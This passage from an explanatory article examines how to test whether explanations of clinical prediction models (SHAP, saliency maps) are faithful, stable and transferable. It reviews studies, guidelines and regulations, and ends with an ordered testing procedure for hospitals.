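
The shape of the model also matters. A linear classifier applies the same rule everywhere, so each explanation can cover the whole population and be checked against every patient. With a curved boundary, an explanation must trade accuracy against coverage. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which cases lie on three nested spheres and the model assigns the middle sphere to a different class from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule is either wrong on at least a sixth of the region it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs,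 that is about one case in 20,000.

These are worst-case results, and an ordinary model with an honest explainer may be easier to audit. The results also don't cover SHAP, which does not specify a region or a rule. Auditors can largely avoid the obstacle if they can run the model on cases they choose, so a hospital buying a model should insist on that right in the contract. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the model.

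### Shuffled labels and planted effects

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and co-workers trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but cannot learn what distinguishes the classes. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not show what the correctly trained network learned. The team also replaced trained weights with random numbers. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps hardly did when the team randomised the later layers.

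Guided Backprop tends to trace edges in the image, so its maps can look like sensible explanations regardless of what the network has learned. This may be why the maps matched the hospital tags so closely in the later experiments, even for networks that did not use the tags.

The same test works for tables of clinical data. A flexible model trained on 40 inputs and shuffled outcomes will still rank five of them as most important. By repeating the shuffling many times, developers can measure how much importance each input gets by chance and compare it with the input's importance in the real model. The test doesn't rule out shortcuts. A shortcut will also score well above chance in the real model, because shuffling the outcomes breaks their link to the shortcut too.

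Planting an effect in the data is a stricter test because the right answer is known. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) used four artificial datasets in which only two to six inputs affected the outcome. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and checked whether the top-ranked inputs were the right ones. The table shows the results for two Shapley-based measures of overall importance, SAGE and Shapley effects. "Events per input" is the number of cases with the rarer outcome divided by the number of inputs.

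| Model | Events per input | Stability of the selection (maximum 1) | Found the right inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.74–0.81 | not consistently |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.82–0.85 | more often |
| XGBoost | 100 | 0.73–0.74 | almost never |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.81–0.83 | most of the time |

A method can select nearly the same inputs each time and still be wrong. With five events per input, a simple step-by-step search was the most stable method, with a score of 0.88, but no method consistently found the right inputs. High model accuracy did not ensure correct rankings either. The XGBoost models had an AUC of 1.0 with both 100 and 200 events per input, but ordinary SHAP rankings rarely identified the right inputs in either case.

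The flexible model needed far more events than logistic regression, though four artificial datasets cannot establish a general threshold. In this test, an explanation may also miss a planted input because the explainer failed or because the model never used that input. Developers can tell which by changing the input and rerunning the model to see whether its output changes.

A hospital can test an explanation method on its own data. It keeps the patients' real inputs, generates artificial outcomes from a known formula, retrains the model on them and checks whether the explanation recovers the formula. This preserves the real correlations and gaps in the inputs, but it cannot reveal errors in the real outcomes because the artificial ones have replaced them.

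### What resampling cannot show

Published clinical studies often test only stability. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (Coppola, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) studied 206 children in three Italian hospitals, 42 of whom received oxygen. The best model had an AUC of 0.97. The researchers computed SHAP values for each of 100 bootstrap samples drawn from the 165 children in the training set. C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation), respiratory distress and three other inputs each ranked in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples. The researchers concluded that the rankings were robust and did not result from sampling variability.

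It is unclear from their description whether they refitted the model on each sample. If they did not, the test shows how the ranking varies with the children being explained, not what another model would have learned. The study also had little data, with about four events per input even when counting only the ten inputs in the main SHAP chart.

A larger problem would remain even if they had refitted the model every time. An effect estimated from one dataset has three parts:

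estimate = true effect + error shared by all the records + chance

Resampling shows how large the last part is likely to be. The shared error is in every sample, so it never appears as variation.

Suppose low blood oxygen is equally common in children with high and low CRP, but doctors find a high CRP alarming. They give oxygen to 40 per cent of the 50 children with high CRP and 10 per cent of the other 115. The recorded difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.5. High CRP will therefore raise the predicted need for oxygen in almost every bootstrap sample, even though the two groups actually need oxygen equally often.

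Respiratory distress may likewise rank highly because it prompts doctors to give oxygen. The guidelines that the hospitals generally followed recommend oxygen for marked distress or for blood oxygen saturation below 92 per cent. About 20 per cent of the children had saturation below 92 per cent on admission, almost the same share as received oxygen during their stay. The model may partly have predicted decisions that doctors were already going to make. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that oxygen use depends on clinical judgement and local protocols, and they call for validation at other hospitals.

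The researchers pooled data from three hospitals. They could instead have trained the model on two hospitals and tested it on the third, repeating this for each combination. A change in the ranking might then have revealed a habit specific to one hospital. But with an average of 14 events per hospital, chance alone could also change the ranking. The test could also miss habits the hospitals share, since all three may follow the same guidelines.

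Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, refitted their models on 50 splits of data from 88 patients recovering from hip-fracture surgery. Each time, they trained on 80 per cent of the patients and computed SHAP values for the rest. Platelet count was among the five most important inputs for predicting recovery of daily activities in 90 per cent of splits with XGBoost but only 32 per cent with a random forest, although the two models' accuracy did not differ significantly.

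Any two of the 50 training sets shared, on average, about three quarters or more of their patients, so explanations would probably differ more between models trained on new groups of 88 patients. Accuracy was also low. For pain relief, bone density, platelet count, sodium and age kept appearing among the top inputs even though the AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, so a consistent explanation doesn't show that a model predicts well.

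Two of the associations ran in unexpected directions. Patients with heart disease were more likely to recover hip function, and those with the weakest bones were more likely to get pain relief. Chen and colleagues suggest that heart patients received closer monitoring and helpful medication, much like the pneumonia patients with asthma. They treat the findings as hypotheses and do not rule out chance.

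Some reports also resample the explained cases while keeping the model fixed. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear summary to a model's predictions and reports the SHAP importance and the direction of each top input, along with the summary's fidelity and stability. Reporting direction separately is useful because an input that raises risk at both extremes can be very important without having an overall direction. The paper presents the result as a description of one fitted model, and other studies that report this kind of stability should do the same.

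### The same explanation at another hospital

Testing on outside patients is better than resampling, but applying SHAP to them is a weaker test than it looks. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model on 8,823 patients in Calgary to predict who would have an invasive angiogram (a catheter-based X-ray of the heart's arteries) within 90 days of a CT scan. They applied the model unchanged to 10,596 patients in Edmonton, where its AUC was 0.687, compared with 0.698 in Calgary. Age, use of nitrates for chest pain, and the lowest recorded HDL cholesterol were the top three inputs in both cities.

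They ran SHAP in the outside cohorts to see whether the model's reasoning transferred. For an unchanged model, much of the agreement between cohorts is built in, because SHAP does not use the new patients' outcomes. A linear model, for example, would give age the same importance in any two cities with the same spread of patient ages, even if age had nothing to do with referral in one of them. The similar AUC is better evidence that the model transfers, because AUC depends on the outcomes.

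SHAP charts can fail to show that a model needs recalibrating. In Ottawa, the third city, 3.0 per cent of patients had an invasive angiogram, compared with 13.2 per cent in Calgary. Chunta and colleagues think different referral habits and access to the procedure explain this better than differences between the patients, and they say the model would need recalibrating to the local rate. If the patients were otherwise alike, recalibration would subtract about 1.6 from each patient's log-odds. That would change the SHAP baseline but none of the contributions, so the charts would look the same before and after.

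*A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* reports a similar result more confidently. How far patients could open their mouths before treatment was the most important input in both the original cohort and an outside cohort of 639, and the paper calls this a strong sign that the predictor generalises. If the same model was used in both cohorts, the ranking alone cannot support that conclusion. *ToxiFusion*, a study of toxic peptides, found that its fixed classifier ranked 676 inputs almost identically on two datasets, with a correlation of 0.999, but cautions that this does not show that a newly trained model would rank the inputs the same way, or that the inputs have a causal role.

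A stronger external test uses the new patients' outcomes. Analysts can check whether predicted and observed risks agree at each level of the most important inputs, for example among patients aged under 50, 50 to 70, and over 70. They can also refit the model several times at each site and check whether the explanations differ more between sites than within them.

### Withholding poor explanations

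Even a method that passes these tests overall will explain the predictions for some patients badly. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding both the prediction and the explanation in such cases and leaving the decision to a person. Its system, REX, learns from examples of good and bad explanations. It estimates an explanation's quality from the attributions and measures of their fidelity and stability, and withholds both outputs if the estimate falls below a threshold.

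REX was tested on five datasets. Its AUC for telling good explanations from poor ones was 0.77 on sleep recordings and 0.67 on artificial breast-cancer records, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 on the three non-medical datasets. The best alternative scored 0.62 on both medical datasets.

Withholding only the predictions the model was unsure about worked very badly on the sleep recordings, with a score of 0.24. Poor explanations in those recordings usually came with more confident predictions than good explanations did. A doctor therefore cannot assume that a confident prediction has a reliable explanation.

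The results on these datasets depend on simulated judgements. Stradiotti and colleagues labelled an explanation good if it was not among the least faithful tenth or the least stable tenth, and if it agreed with a list of relevant inputs. For the medical data, this list came from clinical guidelines. REX received the fidelity and stability measures as inputs, so it already had some of the information used to create the labels. Stradiotti and colleagues also collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations for a separate test.

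Judging explanations by plausibility can also hide a model's faults. If a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate explanation will look implausible, and the system may withhold the evidence that would expose the fault. A hospital should therefore keep withheld explanations for its auditors. It should also compare how often the system withholds results for different groups, since some patients could lose most of the model's benefit.

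### Watching for change after deployment

Patients and record-keeping change after a hospital starts using a model, and outcomes may take months to arrive. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) monitors the model's feature attributions in the meantime, training a second classifier to distinguish the attributions of new patients from those in the original data. If the classifier does better than guessing, the inputs have changed in a way that affects the model's behaviour. Otherwise, it has detected no change.

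Monitoring attributions can produce fewer irrelevant alarms than monitoring the inputs directly. If a laboratory changes the units of a test, for example, the inputs change whether or not the model relies on that test, but the attributions change and trigger an alarm only if it does.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) states that the method it describes cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy without outcomes. If a new treatment halves the risk from kidney disease, for example, the hospital has to collect outcomes to discover that its predictions are now too high. With an event rate of 12 per cent, it needs about 1,000 outcomes to measure the rate to within two percentage points, and more to measure it that precisely for each group.

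### What guidelines and laws ask for

Two of the main guidelines cover research. TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., *BMJ*, April 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models. PROBAST+AI (Moons et al., *BMJ*, March 2025) helps reviewers judge the quality and risk of bias of such models. Neither is legally binding, so each applies when a journal, reviewer or funder adopts it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025, but FDA guidance does not bind developers. The European Union's AI Act is binding and entered into force in August 2024. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.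 Those products include many medical devices.

| Document | Representativeness of the data | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors describe their data sources, how representative these are, and how development and evaluation data differ | No item requires a test of fidelity or stability |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers judge whether the participants and data sources suit the model's purpose | Its four domains are participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis |
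| FDA draft guidance | Developers show that the data reflect the intended patients, and report performance by subgroup | Users need clear information about the device, but no particular explanation method |
| EU AI Act | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Users must be able to interpret the output, and instructions must include information that helps explain it where applicable |

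All four address representativeness more directly than explanations, and none specifies a test that an explanation must pass. A developer could follow the reporting guidelines in full and still publish a SHAP chart that nobody had checked.

Since December 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. An unfaithful explanation might appear to give them that basis but would not. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion.

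### An order for the tests

The order of the tests matters because some failures make later tests pointless. For example, a hospital has no reason to measure an explanation's stability if the model predicts the wrong outcome. It could run the tests in the following order.

1. Write down the decision that the explanation should support, and whether it has to be true of the model or also of the patients. An engineer looking for a fault needs only the former. A doctor choosing a treatment needs evidence about what the treatment does, which no explanation of a prediction model can supply.
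2. Check what the recorded outcome means, when staff entered each input, how they handled missing values, and which patients the records leave out. Correct these faults before training.
3. Test the model's accuracy and calibration, overall and for groups chosen in advance. Stop if its predictions are not good enough to use.
4. Measure the fidelity of the explanation in the same groups, using the number of inputs that doctors will see. Report the intervals and compare the result with an explanation that ignores the model. If fidelity is poor, change the method or use a simpler model.
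5. Retrain on shuffled outcomes and on planted effects. Reject an explanation method that gives much the same answer after shuffling or cannot recover an effect that the model has learned.
6. Retrain the real model on resampled patients and with new seeds, repeating every step from filling in missing values onwards. Report how often each input stays near the top. If correlated inputs keep changing places, give them one joint score.
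7. Leave out each hospital in turn, then test on patients from a hospital that contributed no training data. Use their outcomes, and refit the model there if there are enough patients.
8. Give clinicians realistic cases that include wrong predictions, with and without the explanation. The trial with deliberately biased models shows why this step is necessary. If the explanation does not improve their decisions, leave it out of the clinical display and keep it for auditors.
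9. After deployment, monitor the attributions continuously and collect outcomes from a random sample of patients. Repeat the fidelity and stability tests whenever developers retrain the model or change the background data.

A small hospital will rarely have enough patients to run all of these tests. It can still run the fidelity tests itself, because they don't require outcome data, and ask the developer for the results of the retraining and outside tests. If the developer has none, the hospital can use the explanation to look for faults in the model but has no basis for showing it to doctors as a reason to trust a prediction.
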